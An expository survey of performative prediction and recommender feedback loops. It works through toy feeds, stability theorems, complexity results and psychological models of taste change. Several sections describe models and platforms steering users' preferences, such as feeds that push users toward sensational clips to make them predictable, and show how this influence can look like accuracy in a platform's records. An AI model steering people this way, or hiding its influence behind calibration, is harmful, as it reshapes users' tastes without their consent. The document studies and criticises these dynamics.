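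Average loss in this example also equals (t − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is the click rate. The first term measures how far the prediction is from the click rate. The second measures how unpredictable individual clicks are, and it is small when users almost always or almost never click. The stable model predicts the click rate exactly, so all of its loss comes from the second term. The optimal model's prediction is off by 0.1, which adds only 0.01 to the loss, and its users' clicks are predictable enough that its total loss is still lower.

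Retraining ignores the steering term, since it always treats the latest data as fixed. It can still change users, even though nothing in the training rewards the system for doing so. In the feed example, retraining raises users' taste for clips from 0.2 to 0.667. A feed that picks news or clips by coin toss would raise it to 0.55, so the shift is smaller against that baseline but still there. The platform doesn't gain from the shift, since its loss is 0.222 at the stable model and would be slightly lower, about 0.20, with almost no clips.

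To steer on purpose, a platform needs to know something about the distribution map. In the feed, it could learn enough from two experiments. It could show some users almost no clips and others nothing else, measure click rates of 0.2 and 0.9, draw a straight line between them and calculate the best t. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) analyses a two-stage method like this, which deploys randomly chosen models to estimate how the data respond, then minimizes the predicted performative risk. After a few thousand observations, the method was clearly more accurate than retraining in a simulation of a bank and its loan applicants. The applicants changed only the information they gave the bank, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work when users' tastes change.

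A platform could also use trial and error, making small changes to the model and keeping those that lower the loss, though each trial exposes real users to a different model. Whether this finds the optimum depends on the shape of the performative risk. In the feed example, the risk is highest at t = 0.375 and falls on either side. A platform that started at t = 0.2 and kept only changes that lowered the risk would show fewer and fewer clips and end up near t = 0, while one that started at t = 0.5 would end up showing only clips. Two platforms with the same users and the same objective could therefore push users' tastes in opposite directions because they started with different predictions.

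Miller and colleagues show that, under a condition the feed satisfies, the performative risk has a single valley if sensitivity is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining. Above that, a single valley is no longer guaranteed. The feed's sensitivity of 0.7 is above this threshold of 0.5 but below the retraining threshold of 1, so retraining converges even though the risk is a hill.

### How bad can a stable model be?

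Platforms retrain routinely, so it matters how much worse a stable model can be than an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that the two are never more than 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If people barely respond to the model, ε is small and the stable model is close to the optimal one.

Miller and colleagues point out that this limit is often too loose to be useful. In the feed, the limit is 0.7, which excludes nothing because every possible prediction, from 0 to 1, is within 0.7 of the stable one. They also constructed problems in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. In some of these problems, sensitivity is low enough for retraining to converge to that model.

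Perdomo gives an example with a similar result. Suppose the chance of an event is always 0.01 higher than the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower when the forecast is above 0.5. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average, and continuous statistical tests will detect almost no error. But the average squared loss is about 0.25, the worst available. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would give a loss of 0.01.

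The example shows why influence can be hard to detect from a platform's records. Perdomo notes that data from such a forecaster look as if the forecasts were very good and had no effect. A platform at a stable point could likewise report, correctly, that its predictions match users' behaviour, even though it had changed that behaviour. Comparing the predictions with behaviour from before deployment is more informative. In the feed, the stable prediction of 0.667 would have been badly wrong for users who had seen only news.

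*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result about medical prediction models. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, its use cannot have changed the outcomes it predicts. The proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients who previously all received the same treatment.

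Influence can also make it harder to learn about people the system hasn't reached yet. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study an app that learns from its existing users to predict the behaviour of potential ones. In the worst case, existing users adapt to fit the predictions while the wider population moves away from them, so the app's data make it look more accurate than it is. They prove a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

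### Is a predictable population a success?

The optimal model for the feed gets the best score by showing users only sensational clips until they click on almost all of them. Many people will find this disturbing. The score doesn't measure whether the result is good for users. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) makes the general point that, with squared loss, the optimal rule favours accuracy regardless of how good the outcomes are.

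The direction of the push is also arbitrary from the users' point of view. Suppose that clips could raise their taste only to 0.7, not 0.9, but that the value of the clips stayed the same. The performative risk would then be 0.20 + 0.10t, and the platform would minimize it by switching to showing as few clips as possible, because people who click 70% of the time are harder to predict than people who click 20% of the time.

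Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical case in which the harm is more obvious. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model distinguishes short survival from long even better than before. Someone who evaluated the deployment by this measure alone would consider it a success.

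Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) warn in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that reinforcement learning systems, which are trained to achieve a chosen goal, could anticipate and shape people's behaviour without their consent. The same concern applies to any platform that steers its users' behaviour, including one whose only goal is accurate prediction.

Performative prediction describes how a model can steer its users, but doesn't recommend steering them. A theory that assumes a model never affects its data cannot represent steering, so it cannot be used to object to steering either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner want people to judge a system by its performativity as well as its accuracy and the computation it requires. They also connect steering to how much power a platform has over its users.

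Defenders can add that the loss function doesn't have to measure accuracy. Kim and Perdomo give the example of a loss of 1 − y, where y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. This loss ignores the prediction and rewards only good outcomes. People often make predictions in order to influence outcomes. In Kim and Perdomo's leading case, a school system predicts which students are unlikely to graduate so that it can help them. If the help works, the students graduate, as intended, and the predictions turn out wrong.

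In the feed, the designer can do the same by adding a penalty of c for each unit by which taste rises above 0.2. The loss from showing only clips would then be 0.10 + 0.7c, while the loss from showing almost none would still be about 0.20. Once c is above roughly 0.14, the optimum switches from all clips to almost none. No value of c makes a mixture best, because a penalty of this form doesn't remove the hill in the loss curve between these two extremes.

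This reply successfully defends the mathematics but is less reassuring about how people will use it. In the school example, the good outcome is fairly clear and someone records it. A feed records clicks, and a click on a sensational clip isn't evidence that the user is better off. Replacing y with clicks in Kim and Perdomo's loss gives an average loss of 0.8 − 0.7t, so the optimum is again to show only clips. The designer still has to decide which changes in taste are harmful, without help from the framework.

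The literature isn't entirely neutral either. Perdomo argues that a good predictor needs to steer the data as well as forecast accurately. He sets aside the choice of loss function here and judges predictors by accuracy alone. But a designer who ignored that qualification and followed the advice would build the feed that shows only clips.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) summarizes the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's distinction between two attitudes to this problem. One is to treat influence as potentially good and try to use it well. The other is to try to counteract it by modelling how people will respond and correcting for that. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first lets values shape a model in ways that could undermine its credibility, and the second may give up the benefits of influence.

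### What the map hides

The distribution map goes directly from a model to the data. It contains only the combined effect of two steps, in which a platform turns predictions into recommendations and people respond to them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts a listener's preferences and uses the predictions to build playlists, which then influence what the listener does.

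The platform controls how its predictions determine what users see, but not how users' tastes respond. In the feed, showing clips with frequency t was a design choice. Suppose the platform instead shows whichever type of item has the higher predicted click rate, apart from a rare test of the other type. Users click on news half the time, so outside those tests the platform shows clips only if t is above 0.5. Users' tastes follow the same update rule as before, but the click rate on clips is now a step function of the prediction, about 0.2 for any t below 0.5 and about 0.9 for any t above it.

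There are now two stable models. A platform that starts with a prediction of 0.2 shows news, finds that users rarely click on the test clips, and keeps predicting 0.2. A platform that starts at 0.6 shows clips, sees the click rate rise to 0.9, and settles on that prediction. Counting the original rule, the same users can end up with a long-run taste of 0.2, 0.667 or 0.9. An analyst who knew only the map could not tell how much of the difference came from the users and how much from the display rule, and so could not tell whether a different rule would prevent the shift.

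The distribution map also does not distinguish a change in users' tastes from a change in what they are shown, since both count as performativity. In real data, a large sensitivity could come entirely from the order in which items appear on the screen.

Some other models of how people react to algorithms start from what people want. In strategic classification, for example, loan applicants change the information they report if the better chance of a loan is worth the effort. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) identifies this as the main difference from performative prediction, which assumes that the data respond smoothly and doesn't model anyone's goals. The 2020 theorem is therefore more general, since it holds whatever causes people to respond, but a modeller who wants to know whether users are better or worse off has to add their preferences.

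The map also has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what people saw before. In the feed, this is true only after tastes have settled. In the X experiment, turning the algorithm off did not undo the effects of turning it on, which suggests that the assumption can fail for real users.

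## What if the model's influence is strong, or people change slowly?

The convergence theorem for retraining requires people to respond weakly to changes in the model, and to finish responding before the platform collects new data. A feed that determines most of what someone watches may violate the first condition, and tastes that take months to change violate the second. Much of what researchers know about these cases dates from 2026.

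### A loop with no resting point

Perdomo and colleagues gave a simple example in 2020. Suppose an outcome is 1 when the prediction is at most one half, and 0 when the prediction is higher. If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining raises the prediction to 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining lowers the prediction back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable model exists, although predicting one half is optimal because it gives the lowest possible squared loss, 0.25. The outcome at that prediction is 1, so retraining immediately raises the prediction to 1.

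Jumps like this come from cutoffs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, by Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo, gives the example of schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff. In data from Wisconsin's public schools, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

A feed could behave the same way if people got tired of clips. Suppose the platform shows only clips when it predicts that users will click on more than 50% of them, and otherwise shows news with a rare test clip. Suppose also that users click on 20% of clips when they see only clips, but on 90% when they rarely see one. The platform would then swing between showing all clips and almost none, even though each retrained model would fit the latest data.

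### Finding a stable model can be intractable

If people's response has no jumps, a stable model exists under mild assumptions, but the platform still has to find it. The convergence theorem requires the ratio ρ = εβ/γ to be below 1, and in the original news-and-clips feed it is 0.7. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Nobody knows a fast way to solve the hardest of them, which include computing a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone).

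The proof turns other hard problems into retraining problems. With squared loss, the model that fits best is the average of the data, so retraining copies people's average response. That response could be almost any continuous function of the model. A stable model is then a fixed point, a value that the function leaves unchanged, and fixed points are hard to find in general. To bring ρ close to 1, the proof assumes that people move only a small part of the way from the current model towards the function's value. This doesn't change the fixed points, but an approximate answer has to be more precise to be useful.

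How far ρ must exceed 1 before the problem becomes hard therefore depends on the tolerance, which is how much another retraining could still lower the loss. For a tolerance of 0.001, hard cases exist with ρ no higher than about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for a narrow band of ρ closer to 1, although ordinary retraining can already fail when ρ is exactly 1.

PPAD-hardness rules out an efficient algorithm only if the hardest problems in PPAD don't have one, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. A second result in the same paper holds without this assumption. It applies to algorithms that learn about people only by deploying a model and seeing which model fits the resulting data best. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the model, however fast the computer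 is.

That paper came out in January 2026. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. That hypothesis concerned the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. The PPAD result rests on a different assumption, so it still stands, and Farina and Perdomo rely on it in the 6 November version of their paper.

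Both results describe worst cases with many parameters. When the model is a single number, as in the feed, a platform can find a stable prediction by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The results also don't establish whether users suffer when the search fails. A platform that never finds a stable model keeps changing what people see, which could be better or worse for them than settling on a model that shows them only clips.

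### Mixing models

All of this assumes the platform must settle on one model. Farina and Perdomo let it choose at random among several, which removes the difficulty.

Their method uses online learning, in which an algorithm picks a model each round and then receives the data and the model's loss on them. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. With a no-regret algorithm, regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever data arrive. Several common methods, including gradient descent and retraining on all past data, have this property for suitable losses.

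A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a platform runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then picks uniformly at random among the T models, the resulting mixture is stable to within the regret divided by T. The theorem requires the loss to be bounded but requires no assumption about how people respond.

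The proof is short because a no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, so it also holds when people react to a deployed model. Under this guarantee, the models did about as well on the data they produced as any fixed model would have done on the same data, which is nearly the definition of a stable mixture. The remaining step is to replace the sampled data with their averages, and the sampling errors cancel in expectation.

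In the alternating example, suppose half of the people get a prediction of 0.49 and half get 0.51. The first group's outcomes are all 1 and the second group's are all 0, so the average loss is 0.2601. The best single model on these data predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore within about 0.01 of stability, and moving both predictions closer to 0.5 shrinks the gap.

Ordinary retraining gets close to this if it uses all past data and not only the latest batch. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. After the first two, they alternate between exactly 1/2 and values above 1/2 that get closer to it. In this case the mixture also approaches the optimal model, though Farina and Perdomo note that stable mixtures aren't optimal in general.

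The approach also helps when several platforms influence the same people. An earlier theorem required the square root of the sum of the platforms' squared ρ values to be below 1. Four platforms with a ρ of 0.6 each would fail that test because the value would be 1.2, although each would pass alone. With mixtures, each platform only needs to run a no-regret algorithm on its own data.

Farina and Perdomo say their result helps explain why common training methods don't cause runaway feedback loops. This is true in the sense that the platform loses its reason to retrain, but users can still get a bad feed. In the example where users get sick of clips, the stable mixture consists of models that predict click rates close to 0.5. About four in seven users draw a model slightly above 0.5 and see only clips, which they are tired of. The rest draw a model at or below 0.5 and see almost no clips, though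 they would gladly click on them. No single model would predict these users' clicks better, so the platform has no regret. Regret compares models on the data people actually produced, so it doesn't measure what they would have done, or enjoyed, under a different feed.

### What survives strong influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows the model's influence to be arbitrarily strong but assumes that it has a simple form. The average outcome for an item is a signal, which doesn't depend on the model, plus a feedback coefficient times the model's prediction. In his example, the outcome is how long visitors watch a video, and the signal might be the video's quality. There is feedback because the platform displays a video more prominently when the model predicts that people will watch it longer.

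Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large predictions, equal to a constant times the square of the prediction. Each retraining then gives

new prediction = (signal + feedback × old prediction) / (1 + penalty)

Retraining converges if the absolute value of the feedback is smaller than 1 plus the penalty. With a signal of 1, feedback of 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions starting from 0 are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, growing without limit. With a penalty of 1, they are 0.5, 0.875, 1.156 and so on, converging to 2. Designers normally add such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in its data, but here the penalty limits the effect of the model's influence on its later predictions.

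The limit is an inaccurate forecast, since people watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 when the model predicts 2. But according to Hardt, the ranking is preserved. Two videos with signals of 1 and 2 get predictions of 2 and 4, so the better one stays on top. Without the penalty, the only stable predictions would be −2 and −4, which rank the worse video first, and retraining would move away from them anyway. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a stronger penalty can eliminate meaningful stable models, though in this example it removes only a meaningless one.

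Hardt's rule describes a straight-line response, and Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding the stable model can be hard even with such a response. The two results are compatible because the hard cases restrict each parameter to a range, such as 0 to 1. Without such limits, finding the stable model only requires solving a system of linear equations.

Hardt optimistically concludes that repeated retraining eventually settles on quality, even if a click is 90% due to the platform's ranking and 10% due to an item's quality. Each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 rounds.

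The conclusion about ranking depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt's convergence proof allows the feedback to vary, but the final predictions may then rank items differently from their signals. Suppose a news programme has a signal of 1.2 and feedback of 0.5, while a sensational clip has a signal of 1 and feedback of 1.5. With a penalty of 1, the programme's prediction settles at 0.8 and the clip's at 2. The clip ranks higher because showing it more makes people watch it more. Only a penalty above 5.5 would put the programme first, and both predictions would then be far too low. If tastes for some kinds of content are easier to shift than others, retraining can favour the content that shifts people most.

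The signal may also have little to do with quality, because it includes anything that doesn't depend on the model, such as a compulsive habit a user picked up on another platform. Hardt proves that retraining finds what is stable in people's behaviour, but the proof doesn't cover whether this is good for them.

A similar issue arises when he applies the argument to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. Here the signal is the text that people write. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh human text, the first model's influence shrinks by a tenth per round. This assumes that people keep writing as they did before, but if users start to write like their AI assistants, the signal changes too.

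### Reading the influence from three models

Under Hardt's rule, a platform can work out its own influence from any three successive models. Subtracting one round's update from the next cancels the signal, so each change in the prediction is a fixed multiple of the previous change.

With no penalty, the first three predictions in the original news-and-clips feed were 0.2, 0.34 and 0.438. The changes are 0.14 and 0.098, and dividing the second by the first gives feedback of 0.7. The signal is 0.34 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.2. The stable prediction is 0.2 / (1 − 0.7), or 2/3. The platform could therefore jump to that prediction after two rounds of retraining instead of taking 11 rounds to get close.

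The signal of 0.2 is also users' taste for clips when the feed shows only news. A researcher with three old models could therefore estimate this baseline without running a news-only feed. But the baseline depends on what the feed shows instead of clips. If the platform filled the rest of the feed with something that made people keener on clips than news does, the signal would be higher for the same people.

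The calculation is sensitive to measurement error. If the platform measured the third click rate as 0.448, an error of one percentage point, it would estimate feedback of 0.77 and a stable prediction of 0.81. The changes in click rate get smaller as the process goes on, so the same error would distort a later estimate more.

It also needs the response to be affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the deployed prediction. But Hardt shows that the relation between the prediction and people's behaviour can be curved as long as the loss matches the curve. For click probabilities, it is enough that the log-odds are affine and the platform trains with the standard logistic loss.

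If users' response to the predictions has a jump, the calculation can give a completely wrong answer. In the version of the feed with two stable models, a platform that starts from 0.6 predicts 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The second change is zero, so the calculation gives feedback of zero and a signal of 0.9. A platform that trusted this result would conclude that users had always loved clips and that the feed had no effect on them, even though the feed had raised their click rate from 0.2 to 0.9.

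Drift causes a different error. Suppose the feed has no influence, but a passing fashion raises the click rate on clips through the same three values, from 0.2 to 0.34 and then to 0.438. The calculation again gives feedback of 0.7. Hardt acknowledges that successive changes no longer isolate the feedback when the signal or the feedback varies over time. A platform could separate the feed's influence from fashion by keeping a random group of users on the old model, as in the feed experiments described earlier.

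### People who adjust gradually

The original framework doesn't model people who are still adjusting to a deployed model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which determines the next data distribution from both the deployed model and the current distribution. In one version, the population moves a fixed share of the remaining distance towards its eventual response each round. In another, some groups respond to the latest model while others are still responding to older ones. Stability now requires a model and a distribution such that retraining on the distribution gives the same model and deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged.

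Memory can make retraining fail sooner. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 + ε × (current outcome) + ε × (prediction). Retraining sets the prediction equal to the current outcome, so each round multiplies the outcome by 2ε and adds 1. The process diverges when ε is above 1/2, while the threshold without memory would be 1. In slides for the paper, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2021) show that at ε = 0.4 the predictions converge to 5, which is also optimal. At ε = 0.6, no stable pair of outcome and prediction exists. An institution using a single model then does best by predicting 1, the lowest value allowed, which leads to an outcome of 4.

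In the original news-and-clips feed, memory affects only how quickly tastes settle. Each item moves a user's taste a tenth of the way toward the point where it would settle. In the earlier calculations, the platform waited 44 items for tastes to settle before retraining, but it could also retrain sooner, while tastes are still changing.

| Items between retrainings | Retrainings until the prediction is within 0.01 of 2/3 | Total items each user sees |
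|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 127 |
| 7 | 23 | 161 |
| 44 | 11 | 484 |

Brown and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Waiting for people to settle before retraining takes more time overall but can reduce the number of retrainings. With frequent retraining, users' tastes shift by the same amount after about a quarter as many items.

Their guarantee for ordinary retraining covers only some of the cases in the table. It uses a single number for the influence of the past and of the model, and with squared loss that number must be below 1/2. The guarantee therefore never covers a population that has moved less than halfway towards its new response by the next retraining. It covers the feed with 7 items between retrainings but not with 1, although retraining converges in both cases.

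Brown and colleagues also assume that people eventually forget, so that repeated use of one model always leads to the same distribution, wherever the population started. Under this assumption, a feed's effects can fade slowly after someone turns it off, but they can't last forever. In the X experiment, turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political views after seven weeks. That could mean that views fade slowly, or that the list of followed accounts had changed permanently. Only the first explanation fits the assumption.

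Farina and Perdomo drop the assumption and let the data depend in any way on the whole history of models. No-regret algorithms still achieve an average loss about as low as that of the best fixed model on the same data. But this is a weaker kind of stability, because neither the models nor the data have to settle. People's tastes could drift for decades, and a platform that kept up with them could still meet this standard.

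Slow adjustment can also affect some people more than others. Brown and colleagues simulated a bank whose loan applicants adapt to its model at three different speeds. The fastest group gained more from adapting than the others did until the system converged, after which the bank rejected all three groups at the same rate. The 2021 slides raise the question of whether the optimal point is desirable for recommenders, since retraining can push users towards more extreme and less varied preferences.

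### Slow responses and the incentive to steer

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) criticize the framework in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* for securing accuracy without considering what happens to the population. They study a platform that knows how people respond to its predictions and chooses them to minimize performative risk. Each outcome is yes or no, and the rate of yes is a weighted average of the predicted rate and the rate there would be without the prediction.

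Suppose that rate is 60% and the prediction has a weight of 0.45. A platform that predicts the current rate of 60% is right and leaves people where they were, with a squared loss of 0.24. The platform that minimizes performative risk predicts 100%. This raises the actual rate to 78%, changing the behaviour of almost a fifth of the population, and lowers the loss by only 0.02, to 0.22.

That calculation assumes people adapt before the platform measures its loss. If the platform updates faster than people react, a prediction can't affect the data used to score it. A platform that cares only about the current round then does best with the honest prediction of 60%. But Tsoy and colleagues show that the incentive to steer returns once the platform also counts the next round. If that round counts for 90% as much as the first, the best first prediction is about 65%. The platform accepts some error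 now because the higher prediction makes people more predictable later.

### Changes from outside

People's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the platform. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model the data in each round as a mixture of data that responds to the deployed model and data from an outside source that can change over time.

The outside part of the data makes retraining more stable because it dilutes the model's influence. If at least 40% of the data always come from outside, retraining can work for any ρ below 1/0.6, or about 1.67. But the stable model moves whenever the outside source does, and retraining follows it with a delay. Lee and Zrnic measure this lag by the platform's stability regret, the total amount by which its loss exceeds that of each round's stable model. They prove an upper limit on this regret that grows with the total distance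 the stable model moves. Retraining on the latest data therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly and may work badly when they change sharply and often.

An outside change can also affect users through the model. Suppose 40% of the clicks in the feed's data come from visitors who follow links from elsewhere and never see the feed. If these visitors click on 30% of clips, the stable prediction is 0.41 and regular users' taste for clips settles at 0.49. If the visitors' click rate rises to 60%, the stable prediction rises to 0.62 and regular users' taste to 0.63. The platform has shown its regular users more clips because other people started to like them, and the regular users have come to like them too. This shift doesn't add to stability regret, which compares the platform's loss with that of a stable model that would shift users' tastes in the same way.

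## How do individual tastes move under repeated recommendation?

A click rate of 50% on clips can come from a population where everyone is lukewarm about them, or from one where half the people love them and half can't stand them. Performative prediction treats the two populations alike as long as they produce the same data. A modeller has to follow one person at a time to tell the populations apart.

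Dean and colleagues call a model that does this a formal interaction model. It has three parts:

next user state = f(user state, what the system shows, noise)

what the system observes = g(user state, what the system shows, noise)

next system state = h(system state, what the system observes, noise)

The system state might be an estimate of the person's interests, and it determines what the system shows next.

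In the boredom example described earlier, a user's attention span halves after each video and then rises by the video's quality. Watch time is the video's quality times the attention span. The example doesn't specify how the system updates, so suppose it keeps an estimate of watch time that starts at 1 and moves halfway to each new observation. The system normally sends videos of quality 0.5, but sends one of quality 1 whenever the estimate is below 0.8.

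| Video | Attention span | Quality | Watch time | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.0 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 1.28 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The pattern then repeats, with one good video after every two ordinary ones. The user gets bored and recovers in a regular cycle, although the system has no variable for boredom.

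### Moving towards what you like and away from what you don't

Many models of taste represent people and items the way recommender systems do. Each person and each item is a list of numbers, one for each attribute, such as how political or how funny the item is. To predict a person's rating of an item, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. We can picture the two lists as arrows from the same point. If both arrows have length 1, the predicted rating is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

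Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a rule called biased assimilation, which comes from research on political opinion:

new taste ∝ old taste + η × rating × item

The model then rescales the result to length 1. The number η measures how impressionable the person is. A positive rating pulls the person's taste towards the item, and a negative one pushes it away. If the system keeps showing the same item, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between the taste and the item by 1 + η, so the taste ends up pointing either straight at the item or straight away from it.

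Under this rule, getting high ratings is almost trivial. If a person starts by rating clips at 0.5 and η = 0.1, the rating rises to 0.83 after 10 clips and 0.97 after 20. The platform loses about 4.5 points in total compared with a perfect rating of 1 every time, however long it runs. It only needs to find an item the person likes slightly, not their favourite. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that such dynamics favour systems that learn very little about people and change them instead.

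Hązła and colleagues showed earlier that this rule would split the population into two opposed camps if everyone saw the same items. With personalized feeds, each person's taste instead converges on the item the system picked for them, so people with somewhat different tastes who get the same item end up with identical tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of local variety mode collapse.

### Three rules from psychology

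In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue that modellers should start from effects psychologists have documented. They turn three of these effects into update rules.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In their version, taste moves a fixed fraction γ of the way towards whatever the system shows, whether or not the person likes it:

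new taste = taste + γ × (item − taste)

The clip rule in the invented feed has the same form. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people rated pictures of fictitious products, and each extra exposure to a product shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

Operant conditioning means doing more of what turns out well. In this model, the person compares each item with what they expect, which is a weighted average of their past ratings. If the item is better than expected, their taste moves towards it, and if it is worse, their taste moves towards its opposite. The bigger the difference, the further their taste moves. In simulations, this rule produced booms and busts. A system that always picked the highest-rated item pleased the user, whose taste for it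 grew until their expectations caught up. A slight disappointment then lowered the next rating, which caused a bigger disappointment, and this continued until the user had lost interest in everything. Curmei and colleagues found no record of such swings in the psychology literature, so they treat them as either a prediction to check or a sign that the formula is wrong.

Hedonic adaptation is the return to a usual level of happiness after a change. As an update rule, it moves taste a fixed fraction of the way back to a personal baseline at each step, whatever the feed contains. Combined with exposure, it limits how far a feed can move someone's taste. At the simulations' rates of 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for adaptation, a feed that shows one item forever moves taste ten elevenths of the way from the baseline to that item.

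The evidence for adaptation fits this rule poorly. In the cited studies, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 within a minute, and of a painting by about 12 points over three short viewings. That looks more like boredom with a particular item than a return to a baseline that doesn't depend on the feed. The drop also conflicts with the mere exposure effect, since repetition lowered liking in these studies but raised it in the product study. A modeller can therefore find psychological support for assuming either that repetition raises liking or that it lowers it.

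### One feed, two predictions

Suppose a feed shows only clips to two people, who initially rate them 0.5 and −0.5. The table gives their later ratings under biased assimilation (η = 0.1) and mere exposure (γ = 0.1).

| Clips seen | Likes clips: assimilation | Likes clips: exposure | Dislikes clips: assimilation | Dislikes clips: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
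| 5 | 0.68 | 0.70 | −0.68 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.83 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.97 | 0.82 |

The two rules make nearly the same predictions for the person who likes clips. But the person who dislikes them turns almost completely against them under one rule and becomes a fan under the other.

This makes it hard to choose between the rules using a platform's records. A recommender mostly shows people things it expects them to like, and the rules agree about those. To tell the rules apart, a researcher would have to show people content they dislike, repeatedly and at random.

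### When a click raises the chance of the next one

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models taste as depending on what a person does with an item, not only on seeing it. In the paper's simulations, interest in an item rises by a small amount δ when the person clicks on it and falls by δ when they ignore it. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−interest)), so an interest of 0 means a 50% chance.

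At an interest of 1, the person clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by 0.46δ on average. At an interest of −1, it falls by the same amount on average. Small differences therefore grow, and if the system keeps showing the item, interest eventually heads towards plus or minus infinity.

Jiang and colleagues prove general versions of this. Interest is strongly degenerate if it moves away from its starting point without limit and never comes back. This happens if the steps are bounded and the average step is upward when interest is high and downward when it is low, without shrinking towards zero. Interest is weakly degenerate if it reaches arbitrarily extreme values, even if it returns in between. Weak degeneracy requires little more than some chance that interest rises when it is high and falls when it is low.

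Interest can be weakly degenerate even if it is rarely extreme. Suppose clicks bored people, so that interest fell after each click and rose after each ignored item. Interest would hover around zero, but it would still be weakly degenerate, because with unlimited time an improbable run of ignored items would take it to any level.

In this model, the recommender controls only how fast users' interests become extreme. Jiang and colleagues simulated a pool of 100 items with 5 on display at a time. Every system except a random one soon narrowed its recommendations to about five items, and even random recommendations led to extreme interests, though more slowly. Adding a little randomness to a system that knew users' interests exactly made those interests become extreme faster, because the system discovered items whose appeal reinforced itself more quickly. Adding more randomness slowed the process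 down.

The most effective remedy was to keep adding new items, so that no item had to appear forever. Growing the pool at a steady rate stopped the degeneration for the random system and the two that learned from clicks while exploring, but not for the systems with perfect information about the user. In a different model, where tastes move towards the recommendations, *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* also finds that systems that explore less can polarize their users.

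Curmei and colleagues object that nobody has unlimited interest in anything. Jiang and colleagues can partly answer this, since their theorems also hold on a bounded scale, where interest moves to one end or the other. But the click rate still goes to 0 or 1, and Curmei and colleagues doubt that real people end up consuming one type of content almost all the time.

### Boredom and memory

Another family of models adapts the multi-armed bandit, the algorithm behind the comics experiment, to people whose enjoyment depends on what they have already been shown. In one version that Dean and colleagues summarize, each kind of content has a level of satiation. Suppose that at every step, satiation rises by 1 if the system showed that content and then halves, and that enjoyment is 0.8 − 0.4 × satiation.

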